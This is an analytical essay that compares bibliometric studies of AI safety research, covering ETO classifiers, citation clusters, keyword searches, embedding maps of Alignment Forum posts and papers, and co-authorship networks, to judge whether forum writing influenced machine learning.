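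The reward-learning clusters grew more steadily and contained more papers from the early 2010s. The United States again came first, the EU was second with little recent growth, and China had risen to third. The most cited work was Brenna Argall and colleagues' 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. The next two were papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers what reward would explain it: "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004), and "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" by Ng and Stuart Russell (2000).

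Two of these three works are older than LessWrong, and the third came out the year the site opened, so this research can't have begun on the forums. Later papers in the same clusters could still have drawn on forum posts, but the citation counts of the older works don't show whether they did.

The search began with alignment terms, but all the reward-learning clusters it found belonged to research on how people and robots interact. Much of this research aimed to make robots more responsive to their users, and Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning was an awkward fit for "AI safety". They also noted that reward-learning work using deep reinforcement learning might have ended up in general reinforcement-learning clusters, which they would not have counted. Their count could therefore have missed some early research on training AI from human feedback, now a standard part of building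 language models.

Another cluster was much closer to what people discuss on the forums. It had 1,268 papers on superintelligence, risks from AI and the future of AI more generally, and about 41% of them were relevant to safety. Fewer than half counted as AI papers, so the cluster did not meet the entry criterion and appears only in an appendix. Its most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), followed by "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues turned philosophical worries about AI into technical problems. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) came next.

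This cluster suggests that papers about long-term risk tended to cite each other and formed a literature separate from the one on adversarial examples. However, each article belongs to only one cluster, so works that connect two literatures are hard to see. For example, "Concrete Problems" is in the cluster about AI futures, although Amodei and colleagues wrote it for machine-learning researchers and many of the papers citing it may be in other clusters.

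The brief is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared nine months before ChatGPT and used clusters that CSET had already replaced, though Toner and Acharya list the closest new match to each. More recent data suggest that language models have become a major subject. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* gives a cluster called "Security and Safety of Language Models" a growth rating of 99.97, which means that it grew faster over three years than 99.97% of the map's clusters. The rating doesn't measure size, so it doesn't show that the cluster is now larger than research on adversarial examples.

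### ETO's figures since 2024

ETO now counts safety articles individually with a classifier, a program that sorts articles into categories, instead of choosing clusters. It published figures in *The state of global AI safety research* in 2024 and updated them in *Still a drop in the bucket* in 2025. Its statistics page, *AI safety*, covers the years up to 2024.

| | 2024 figures | 2025 update | Latest figures |
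|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| Share with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Share with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The last total is an estimate from the 11,829 articles with US authors, which make up 21% of the whole. Each column covers six years and shares five of them with the next column, so the rise from 30,000 to 45,000 does not represent one year's growth.

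The number of safety articles rose by 315% between 2017 and 2022 in the 2024 figures, and by 312% between 2018 and 2023 in the 2025 update. Safety's share of all AI research was about 2% in both releases because the rest of the field was growing quickly too. The average safety article had 33 citations in the 2024 figures and 28 in the update, compared with 16 for AI articles in general in both. The update replaced articles from 2017 with articles from 2023, which had had little time to collect citations, so the drop from 33 to 28 doesn't show that safety research lost influence.

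In the 2025 update, Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford had published the most safety articles. In the latest figures, Carnegie Mellon is first with 646, Tsinghua University second with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences third with 494. Tsinghua leads among highly cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. These are large institutions with many AI researchers, which fits the view that safety is an ordinary part of machine learning. But affiliations don't show whether an author also reads or posts on LessWrong.

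The US share probably fell from 40% to 21% because ETO changed its data sources and its software for recognising organisations in October 2025, not because of a real change in who does the research. The 2025 update implies about 13,500 articles with US authors (30% of 45,000), but the latest figures give only 11,829. The later period leaves out 2018 and adds 2024. Since ETO reports that US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the total should have risen, unless American researchers wrote far more about safety in 2018 than in 2019. Many articles have no recorded affiliation, and any change in the number of these articles will alter every country's share.

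### What ETO counts as AI safety

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. The definition is deliberately broad and covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and the testing and monitoring of systems in use. It includes papers on gender bias in a language model as well as papers on whether the model deceives its users.

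ETO leaves out research agendas, arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean, most work on privacy, and studies of the safety field itself. It is also less likely to count policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for later work. Staff treat unclear cases as not being about safety. Many influential forum posts are agendas or attempts to frame a problem, so many of them could fail to count as safety research even if they were in the corpus. "Risks from Learned Optimization" is about alignment, which ETO includes, but its main achievement was to describe a problem and give it a vocabulary, so it could be classified either way.

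To train the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them using the same written definition, and agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords, and used them to produce rough labels for a larger set of articles. The classifier learned from those labels. In a test, 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety really were, and it found 79.8% of the safety articles.

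If those rates held for the 45,000 articles in the 2025 update, about 33,000 would be correct and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 others. The true total would be about 41,000, close to the reported figure only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. But the rates may not hold, because the labelled articles came partly from safety conferences and workshops, and false positives usually make up a larger share of a classifier's results when the target is rare.

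Some of the rules also used the year of publication. This is reasonable if recent papers are more likely to be about safety, but it could exaggerate growth if the classifier learned to favour recent papers.

The totals depend heavily on how safety is defined. Toner and Acharya compared their 15,197 papers with 1.9 million papers in AI clusters and concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research. ETO's later figure of 2% doesn't mean that the share has doubled, because the two methods count different papers. Toner and Acharya's brief covered three areas and missed any safety paper outside its eight clusters, while ETO's classifier can pick out single articles from anywhere and includes subjects such as bias.

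Different definitions can also give nearly the same total. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes 18 clusters on "trustworthy AI" that contained 29,858 articles over five years. ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles over a similar period. The two definitions only partly overlap, so the match is mostly a coincidence.

### Searching for the phrase "AI safety"

A keyword search is simpler and much narrower. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They found 608 works published between 1995 and June 2025, 81.58% of them from 2021 or later. The annual number rose from 38 in 2020 to 198 in 2024, and had already reached 120 for 2025 by 20 June.

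Part of this rise may come from a change in vocabulary. Someone who worked on adversarial examples in 2018 might have called the subject robustness or security, and might call the same work AI safety today. The search can't distinguish this relabeling from growth in safety research.

It also leaves out most of the research that CSET counts. The most cited of the 608 articles, on independent audits of AI, had 104 citations, while "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" had more than 6,000. Yet the 20 most cited works include a review of methods for monitoring aircraft batteries.

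The narrow search also produces a different list of leaders. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie for first place with 25 works each. Roman Yampolskiy, a Louisville computer scientist who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, also has 25, so a single prolific author can put his university at the top of the list. Among countries, the United Kingdom is second with 19% of the works, well ahead of China with 8%. In all of ETO's figures, China is second.

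Azmi and colleagues also report that governance studies form fairly isolated clusters, with less than 10% "cross-referencing". The maps they describe are of co-authors and keywords, and they don't explain how they counted references from one group to the other, so the figure can't yet be relied on as a measure of citations between the two literatures.

The study didn't look for citations of forum posts, but its sample would be a convenient place to start. Scopus keeps references to documents it doesn't index, so the reference lists of all 608 works could include LessWrong posts. The citation rate in this sample would probably be too high for safety research as a whole, because authors who use the phrase "AI safety" are more likely to know the forums than authors who write about noisy training data.

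### Following citations outward

The database that Claude read in 2026 relies on citations rather than a phrase or a map. Its author started with about 350 papers and added safety papers that cited at least three of them. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers published since 2020.

This method can find a safety paper that never uses the word "safety", but it only works forwards in time because it adds papers that cite earlier ones. It can easily miss an early paper that wasn't on the starting list. The author acknowledges that the collection is biased towards the starting papers and probably has gaps in 2020 and 2021. Growth since 2020 in this database would therefore partly reflect how the author built it.

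The three-citation rule also favours researchers who know the safety literature well. A robotics researcher might change her whole approach after reading one alignment paper. If her next paper cites no other safety paper, the rule excludes it, even though it shows the kind of influence on ordinary machine learning that people argue about. The rule also excludes a paper that cites three forum posts but none of the starting papers.

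The author has been working on a way to add posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other blogs, using an existing collection of alignment writing. A combined database could be used to count citations in both directions if it kept every document's full reference list. Its papers would still be ones that cite the safety literature heavily, so the counts would be weak evidence about machine learning in general.

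### Which changes since 2020 are comparable

The four designs produce totals that differ by a factor of more than 70:

| Source | What it includes | Years | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Papers in eight citation clusters | up to 2021 | 15,197 |
| ETO | Articles that a classifier marks as safety | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Works with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords | 1995–June 2025 | 608 |
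| Database read by Claude | Papers linked by citations to about 350 others | since 2020 | nearly 4,000 |

These totals are not comparable with one another. The safest comparisons come from a single release of ETO's data, which applies one version of the classifier to every year. In the latest release, articles with Chinese authors increased by 365% between 2019 and 2024, those with German authors by 139% and those with US authors by 66%. China's much faster growth is probably real, but the exact figures are doubtful because the corpus is missing many Chinese journals and ETO warns that the latest two years may be incomplete. The Scopus series is also consistent if read as a record of how often authors use two phrases.

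Changes in the US share between ETO's releases are not comparable, and neither are the cluster lists from before and after December 2025. The current map's safety search filter returns any cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles are about safety, according to ETO, whereas the 2022 brief required 40%. The lower threshold alone could explain a longer list of safety clusters today.

None of the comparable changes shows whether machine-learning papers have come to rely more or less on forum posts. Adding the posts to CSET's corpus would not be enough to show this, because the clustering does not account for the direction of citations and, since December 2025, can also group documents only because they use similar words. ETO notes that clusters can reflect a common topic, a common language or professional ties, since researchers may be more likely to cite people they know.

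For each cluster, the map lists the clusters that cite it most and the clusters it cites most. These lists are the one place where the map records the direction of citations. If forum posts formed their own cluster, the lists would show whether papers cited posts more than posts cited papers. Readers could already use them to see whether research on language-model safety cites the literature on AI futures more than that literature cites it.

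CSET could also count references to the forums without adding forum posts to its corpus. The corpus includes the full text of many papers from arXiv and Semantic Scholar, and their reference lists should contain the URLs of any forum posts they cite.

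## Text maps that place forum posts and papers together

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues put forum posts and papers on one map by comparing their wording, which requires no reference lists. Nobody appears to have published a newer map of alignment research that includes the forums. CSET built its map without forum posts, so it can't show where they would fall among the papers.

### What is on the map

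Kirchner and colleagues mapped 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. They also gathered blogs, books, interviews and wiki entries but did not map them. They downloaded the forum posts on 21 March 2022, leaving out meetup announcements. For the papers, they started with a 2020 bibliography of AI safety research, added papers from other reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches, and removed any that weren't about alignment.

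Almost any Forum post could appear on the map, but a paper appeared only if the team noticed it and judged it suitable. The map can therefore help compare the Forum with alignment papers, but it is of little use for studying the Forum's influence on the rest of machine learning.

### From words to positions

The first step was to turn the title and abstract of each document into a text embedding, a list of 768 numbers, using SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Many forum posts have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead. This is a reasonable substitute, but an abstract summarises a whole paper, while a post may open with an anecdote or a reply to another post. These differences in format could separate posts and papers even when they are about the same thing.

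SPECTER also brings citations into the map indirectly. According to *SPECTER* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, its developers trained it on citations between scientific papers. Each training example has a paper *q*, a paper *p* that it cites, and a paper *n* that it doesn't cite. Training reduces the quantity

$$\max\{0,\; d(q,p) - d(q,n) + m\}$$

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a fixed margin. The quantity is zero once *p* is closer to *q* than *n* is, by at least *m*. After training, the model needs only the text. Two documents can therefore be close because they read like papers that cite each other, even if neither cites the other. It would be circular to use that closeness as evidence of a citation link. The distances may also be less reliable for forum posts, since the model learned from scientific papers.

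Kirchner and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the data from 768 dimensions to two so that it could be plotted. UMAP finds each document's nearest neighbours and arranges the documents on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. The team set the number of neighbours to 250. Other settings gave similar maps, except that the map became unstable below 40. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so the distance between two far-apart groups means little.

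To divide the documents into clusters, the team applied k-means to the embeddings. The user of this method chooses the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. The algorithm places *k* centres among the points, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. The aim is to make this sum small:

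$$\sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in c} \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the embedding of a document and *μ_c* is the centre of its cluster. The smallest possible sum falls as *k* rises and reaches zero when every document has its own cluster, so the sum alone can't determine how many clusters to use. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the sum for different values of *k* and chose five, a choice they acknowledge is partly subjective.

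K-means also returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whether or not the documents form natural groups. The user could probably find a sensible name for each cluster either way.

### The five clusters

| Cluster | Subject | Documents | Most prolific authors (articles) | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) | arXiv |
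| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical questions about advanced AI | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), Gordon Worley (11) | Alignment Forum |
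| Value alignment | Learning what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |

The sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 documents on the map. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some of the counts may come from a newer version of the dataset, which they published in June 2022.

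Kirchner and colleagues named the algorithm's clusters themselves. They looked at who had written the most in each cluster, chose labels that fitted those researchers, and then checked the labels against the most common words. SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, so it is informative that different people dominate different clusters. But the labels partly reflect what the team already knew about those people, and the team called the labels "putative".

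Theoretical work was concentrated on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. The leading authors fit this pattern. Levine, Abbeel and Dragan are Berkeley professors who publish at machine-learning and robotics conferences, while Garrabrant and Demski worked at MIRI and posted much of their research on the Forum. But the division is far from complete. The two applied clusters contain 1,160 documents and the whole map has only 707 papers, so several hundred documents in those clusters are probably forum posts.

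The result for governance is less convincing because the map leaves out 323 reports in the dataset that were available only as PDFs. Governance researchers often publish through institutes, as Dafoe did with his 2018 research agenda. If the map included those reports, the Forum might no longer look like the main place for governance research.

The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster account for up to 444 of its 988 documents (45%), compared with up to 75 of 593 (13%) in tool alignment. These are upper limits because any articles they wrote together are counted more than once. A cluster's centre is the average of its documents, so someone with 154 articles affects it much more than someone with one. The foundations cluster could therefore partly reflect the vocabulary of a few prolific writers rather than a research area.

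### Citations from alignment papers to other AI research

Kirchner and colleagues used reference lists only to find papers they could treat as examples of ordinary AI research. They called the 707 alignment papers "level-0" and collected the arXiv papers that these cited. After removing any that were already among the 707, they had 1,679 "level-1" papers.

All of these citations run from an alignment paper to a paper outside the alignment set. They are evidence that alignment researchers drew on wider AI research, which nobody in the dispute over AI safety's origins denies. Studying the opposite direction would require collecting papers that cite the 707 or checking what the 1,679 cite. Both sets consist of arXiv papers, so this analysis doesn't include the forum posts.

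The figure of 1,679 also looks low. That is fewer than three new papers for each alignment paper, although machine-learning papers usually have dozens of references. Alignment papers often cite the same works, and many of their references are to books or journal articles, but the software may also have recognised only some of the references, such as those with an arXiv number. The figure is therefore not a safe measure of how much alignment research depends on machine learning.

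The dataset could still be useful for counting citations to the forums. It is public and contains the articles' texts, so someone could search the 707 papers for forum addresses if the conversion to plain text kept the bibliographies. This would give the share of known alignment papers that cited a forum post up to early 2022, not the share for machine learning as a whole.

### A classifier and a false decline

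The first version of Kirchner and colleagues' data showed a steep fall in the number of alignment papers on arXiv after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They suspected a gap in their collection rather than a shift by researchers from papers to posts, because they had started from a 2020 bibliography and extended it by hand.

They built a classifier to find the missing papers. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each of a paper's 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

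$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The team trained the weights on 80% of the level-0 and level-1 papers, aiming for scores close to 1 for level-0 papers and close to 0 for level-1 papers. It kept the other 20% for testing.

On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen level-1 paper. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two alignment papers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two level-1 papers score 0.6 and 0.2, the alignment paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

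An AUC of 0.75 is different from an accuracy of 75%. About 70% of the papers in the two sets are level-1, so a program that labelled every paper "not alignment" would be right about 70% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5.

Kirchner and colleagues call this performance good. It seems moderate, since an ordinary paper outscores an alignment paper in a quarter of all pairs. The test was hard, though, because alignment researchers had chosen to cite the level-1 papers. Many of these papers are therefore on related subjects, and some may be alignment papers that the bibliographies missed. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, which was a much easier task.

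It also classified Alignment Forum posts as alignment research, although its training data included none. The posts' wording is closer to that of papers about alignment than to that of the AI papers that alignment researchers cite. This is good evidence that the two media share a subject, but it's hardly surprising, because people had picked the papers for being about alignment.

The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 above 75% to the dataset. With these papers included, the decline disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose as fast as the number of Forum posts. The additions did not disrupt the five clusters, but they filled some of the space between alignment foundations and agent alignment. Part of the apparent separation between theory and applied work therefore came from missing papers.

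The original decline was almost certainly false, but the corrected growth rate isn't reliable either. ArXiv's AI section grew enormously over the same period. If the classifier wrongly accepted a constant share of that section's papers, the number of false matches would have risen every year, and alignment research would have appeared to grow even if it hadn't. These curves are therefore not reliable enough to date a shift between forum posts and papers.

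### From similar wording to influence

Posts and papers tend to lie in different parts of the map, but there is no sharp boundary between them. The overlap could come from people publishing the same work twice, so it doesn't necessarily show that ideas passed from one to the other. For example, the posts and the preprint of "Risks from Learned Optimization" should lie almost on top of each other on any map that included both. Christiano and Hubinger wrote both posts and papers, and presumably used similar words in each.

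Shared vocabulary can make texts look related when their authors have never read each other. Researchers often measure the closeness of two embeddings *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two texts' vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a finance paper that matches news topics to categories of AI risk, warns that this value may be high merely because both texts contain words common in discussions of AI risk. The same problem affects a map of alignment research, because a forum post and a conference paper that both discuss agents, rewards and human preferences will share many words even if their authors have never read each other's work.

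The clusters also depend on what goes into the embeddings. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) applied k-means to arXiv papers from several sciences, using abstracts, short factual statements extracted from them, or both. With abstracts alone, one cluster was 86% mathematics; with both, one was 93% mathematics. With only the statements, the largest subject in one cluster of 875 papers was mathematics, at just 34%. Another run on abstracts grouped a large share of the general relativity papers with theoretical particle physics. If the boundaries between well-established sciences can move this much, the boundary between "value alignment" and "alignment foundations" is probably not very firm.

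Distance on the map also has no direction, so it can't show whether a post influenced a paper or the paper influenced the post. Publication dates help a little, and Kirchner and colleagues coloured the map by date. They describe alignment foundations as the historical origin of alignment research because the earliest documents on the map tend to be in that cluster. But the map leaves out the 1,679 level-1 papers, and an idea can look as if it started on the Forum only because earlier work is missing. If the map included everything that alignment papers build on, some of its oldest documents might well be machine-learning papers, such as the early work on inverse reinforcement learning from 2000 and 2004.

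Kirchner and colleagues make few claims about influence. They warn that similar wording within a cluster doesn't imply similar methods or a common research agenda, and that their descriptions may soon be outdated because the field is growing so fast. They also admit that mapping only two sources could exclude whole lines of research, though they think a strong bias is unlikely because people often cross-post or announce blog posts and reports on the Forum. This is a fair defence for work by people who use the Forum, but it doesn't cover papers by people who have never heard of it.

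### Later maps without forum posts

Researchers have made several text maps of safety and alignment since 2022, none of which includes the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review of 383 papers, includes a map of terms, in which a line joins two terms if they occur in the same title or abstract. The map only includes terms that appear in at least ten papers. A rare term from the forums could easily fall below that threshold even if a few papers relied on it heavily.

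Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also read the papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", and one of its most cited examples was about corrigibility, a common subject on the forums. This result fits the view that the forums' concerns are a small part of published safety research, but it depends on what the databases index. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh focused on peer-reviewed work to ensure a standard of quality and rigour, and they say that a comprehensive analysis would include LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the recent work on language models.

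A 2026 map covers only research on language. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, studied how researchers decide what counts as socially desirable behaviour in an AI system. They used the ACL Anthology, the main archive of conference papers in computational linguistics, and narrowed it down in stages:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 | 37,260 |
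| At least two keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" or "feedback" | 1,089 |
| After removing clusters on unrelated subjects | 790 |
| About alignment, according to human readers | 497 |
| About text and the social side of alignment | 281 |

The final map has ten topics. The largest group of papers, 75 of the 281, treats alignment as a matter of collecting people's preferences and training models to satisfy them. Dönmez and Falenska say they used only one archive because it allowed a large-scale analysis of manageable size. They leave other venues to future work and don't discuss the forums specifically.

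Their filtering shows that papers can share keywords without sharing a subject. More than a third of the 790 papers were not about alignment, even though they contained at least two of the keywords and had passed a round of automatic clustering. "Alignment" can also mean, for example, matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. Even among the final 281, the automatic topics sometimes differed from the human labels, in some cases because papers used the same keyword in different senses. A map that places forum posts near papers because both mention "values" would also need to be checked by hand.

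Newer technology is now available for making maps like Kirchner and colleagues'. On its *SPECTER* page, Ai2 now tells users to switch to a successor, SPECTER2. One project that uses SPECTER2, ai-safety-graph's *AI Safety Pipeline & Visualisation*, collects papers from arXiv, filters them for relevance to safety and offers three clustering methods, including k-means. It includes no forum posts, which may be only because arXiv, unlike the forums, supplies titles and abstracts in a standard format.

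### Shared subjects, few references

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares AI safety with AI ethics, which here means research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI. The comparison is a rare check on how far papers on similar subjects actually engage with each other. It uses 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, 35 organisations that work on safety, and individual researchers.

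They measured how similar the two fields' papers were in each year. For a year with *n* ethics papers and *m* safety papers, they paired every ethics paper with every safety paper and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(e_i, s_j)$$

where *e_i* and *s_j* are the embeddings of the two papers in a pair. A change in this average would be hard to interpret. If both fields turned from image classifiers to chatbots, it could rise without anyone reading the other side. It could also miss a small group of researchers who were reading each other closely. With 200 papers in each field there are 40,000 pairs, and raising the similarity of ten pairs from 0.2 to 0.9 would increase the average by less than 0.0002.

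Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's main conclusions rest on other analyses. They sorted the papers by subject and found that both fields study how to interpret models, how to learn people's values and preferences, and whether benchmarks measure what they should. They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and score how directly each one engaged with the other field. They instructed the model not to count using the other field's topics or methods as engagement on its own.

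The researchers classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor brought the two fields' concerns together. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Yet among the disengaged safety papers, 28% of the subject categories came from the list drawn up for ethics. Researchers can evidently work on many of the same problems as another group while paying almost no attention to that group's work. Safety and ethics researchers also mostly write papers with people from their own field.

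The exact percentages deserve some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, the extent to which a paper combines the two fields' concerns. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own judgement if persuaded. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then their judgements were no longer independent of the model's. The finding that most papers ignore the other field probably still holds, because only a great many errors could overturn a share of 95%.

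Ethics and safety papers may relate to each other differently than forum posts and machine-learning papers do. Still, the result is a strong reason not to infer from Kirchner and colleagues' map that forum users or machine-learning researchers read the other group's work.

The term "mesa-optimization" is one of the few signs of forum influence in this comparison. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it among the concerns found mostly in safety papers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced the term for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Two groups are unlikely to invent such an odd word independently, so it is better evidence of a connection than general similarity. But it can't show whether a later author found the term in the forum posts or in the preprint.

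Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no specific reason for leaving out forum posts. They note that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, citing Kirchner and colleagues among others, but add only preprints. In their limitations, they say that the dataset reflects formal discourse and may miss shifts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. However, they chose which organisations and researchers to include partly by using "Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety", a 2024 survey published on LessWrong. They credit it in their reference list to several authors, including the usernames "technicalities" and "Stag", but don't mention the site.

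## Co-authorship networks since 2015

Two teams have studied who writes AI safety papers together, rather than who cites whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, compares safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, using conference papers from 2020 to 2025. A group of social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Both networks are evidence about how closed safety research is to outsiders, which matters for the dispute over where the field comes from. They are not evidence about LessWrong, because neither team included forum posts or recorded which authors use the forums.

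### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller started with every paper from twelve venues. Four cover AI in general (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or security (AIES, FAccT and SaTML). They left out preprints, partly because authors often post a paper on arXiv while waiting for a conference decision, so the same work could count twice.

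Roytburg and Miller then searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms include "corrigibility" and "reward hacking", but also everyday words such as "testing" and "validation". The ethics terms include "algorithmic bias", "misinformation" and "copyright". In a trial on 225 papers, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics. This reduced the set from about 11,800 papers to 6,442.

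Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between them. That figure seems to be their plain agreement rate, since they agreed on 111 of the 120 (92.5%). A true kappa would be lower because it corrects for chance agreement. The model still did well, matching one checker on 109 papers and the other on 113.

The labels come from the search terms rather than the model. A paper's score is the share of its matched terms that are safety terms, so three safety terms and one ethics term give 0.75. Papers that score 1 are labelled safety, those that score 0 are labelled ethics, and the rest are labelled mixed. Authors are scored from their papers in the same way, so someone who writes one paper about interpretability and another about misinformation is a mixed author.

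| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, because Roytburg and Miller found the full network too sparse to analyse. Of these people, 51% are mixed, compared with 9% of authors with a single paper. Mixed papers alone probably can't explain the difference. If each paper had a 9.5% chance of being mixed, an author would need about seven papers to have an even chance of writing a mixed one. Many of the mixed authors have presumably written at least one safety paper and one ethics paper.

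### The measures on a small graph

An invented network of six authors is enough to define the measures. Aziz, Baker and Cho work in safety departments, and Diaz, Eze and Fox work in ethics departments. Six pairs have written a paper together: Aziz and Baker, Aziz and Cho, Baker and Cho, Cho and Diaz, Diaz and Eze, and Eze and Fox.

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here, five of the six links do, so homophily is 83%.

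The shortest path between two authors is the smallest number of links, or hops, that connect them. The shortest path from Aziz to Eze is three hops, through Cho and Diaz. Four of the nine pairs with one author from each field are at most two hops apart, so cross-group reachability at two hops is 44%.

Bridge concentration is the share of cross-group shortest paths that pass through the best-connected authors. Cho has three co-authors, more than anyone else. The paths from Aziz and Baker to the three ethics authors all pass through Cho, which makes six of the nine, or 67%. (Cho's own three paths start at Cho, so they don't count.)

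None of these numbers means much without a null model, a randomised version of the network that gives the value to expect by chance. One null model keeps all the links and deals the six labels out again at random. Averaged over every possible deal, the results are:

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 83% | 40% |
| Cross-group paths through Cho | 67% | 40% |
| Cross-group pairs within two hops | 44% | 67% |

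The other null model randomly changes who works with whom, while keeping each person's number of co-authors the same. For example, it might replace the links Aziz–Baker and Diaz–Eze with Aziz–Eze and Baker–Diaz. Roytburg and Miller used 1,000 random versions of each null model.

### Testing the 83.1%

Homophily in the real author network was 83.1%, which Roytburg and Miller describe as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2% were to another ethics author. Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking two papers if they share an author, and found homophily of 71.2%.

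That description can't be right for the whole network, in which half of the authors are mixed. Let *SS*, *EE* and *SE* be the numbers of safety–safety, ethics–ethics and safety–ethics links. If *SS* is 73.5% of *SS* + *SE*, then *SS* is 2.77 times *SE*. In the same way, *EE* is 2.14 times *SE*. Overall homophily would then be

$$\frac{SS+EE}{SS+EE+SE} = \frac{2.77+2.14}{2.77+2.14+1} \approx 0.831$$

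which is exactly the published figure. The calculation therefore seems to have only two groups in it. Either the links of mixed authors are missing, or each mixed author counts as belonging to one side.

When two groups are similar in size, chance alone produces a lot of homophily. The same percentages imply that about 55% of link ends belong to safety authors and 45% to ethics authors, so random mixing would put 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%, of links within a group. The simplest correction in the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) is to divide the observed share by the chance share, which gives about 1.6 for the real network and 2.1 for the six invented authors. Collaboration within groups does exceed chance, but by less than "four out of five collaborations" suggests.

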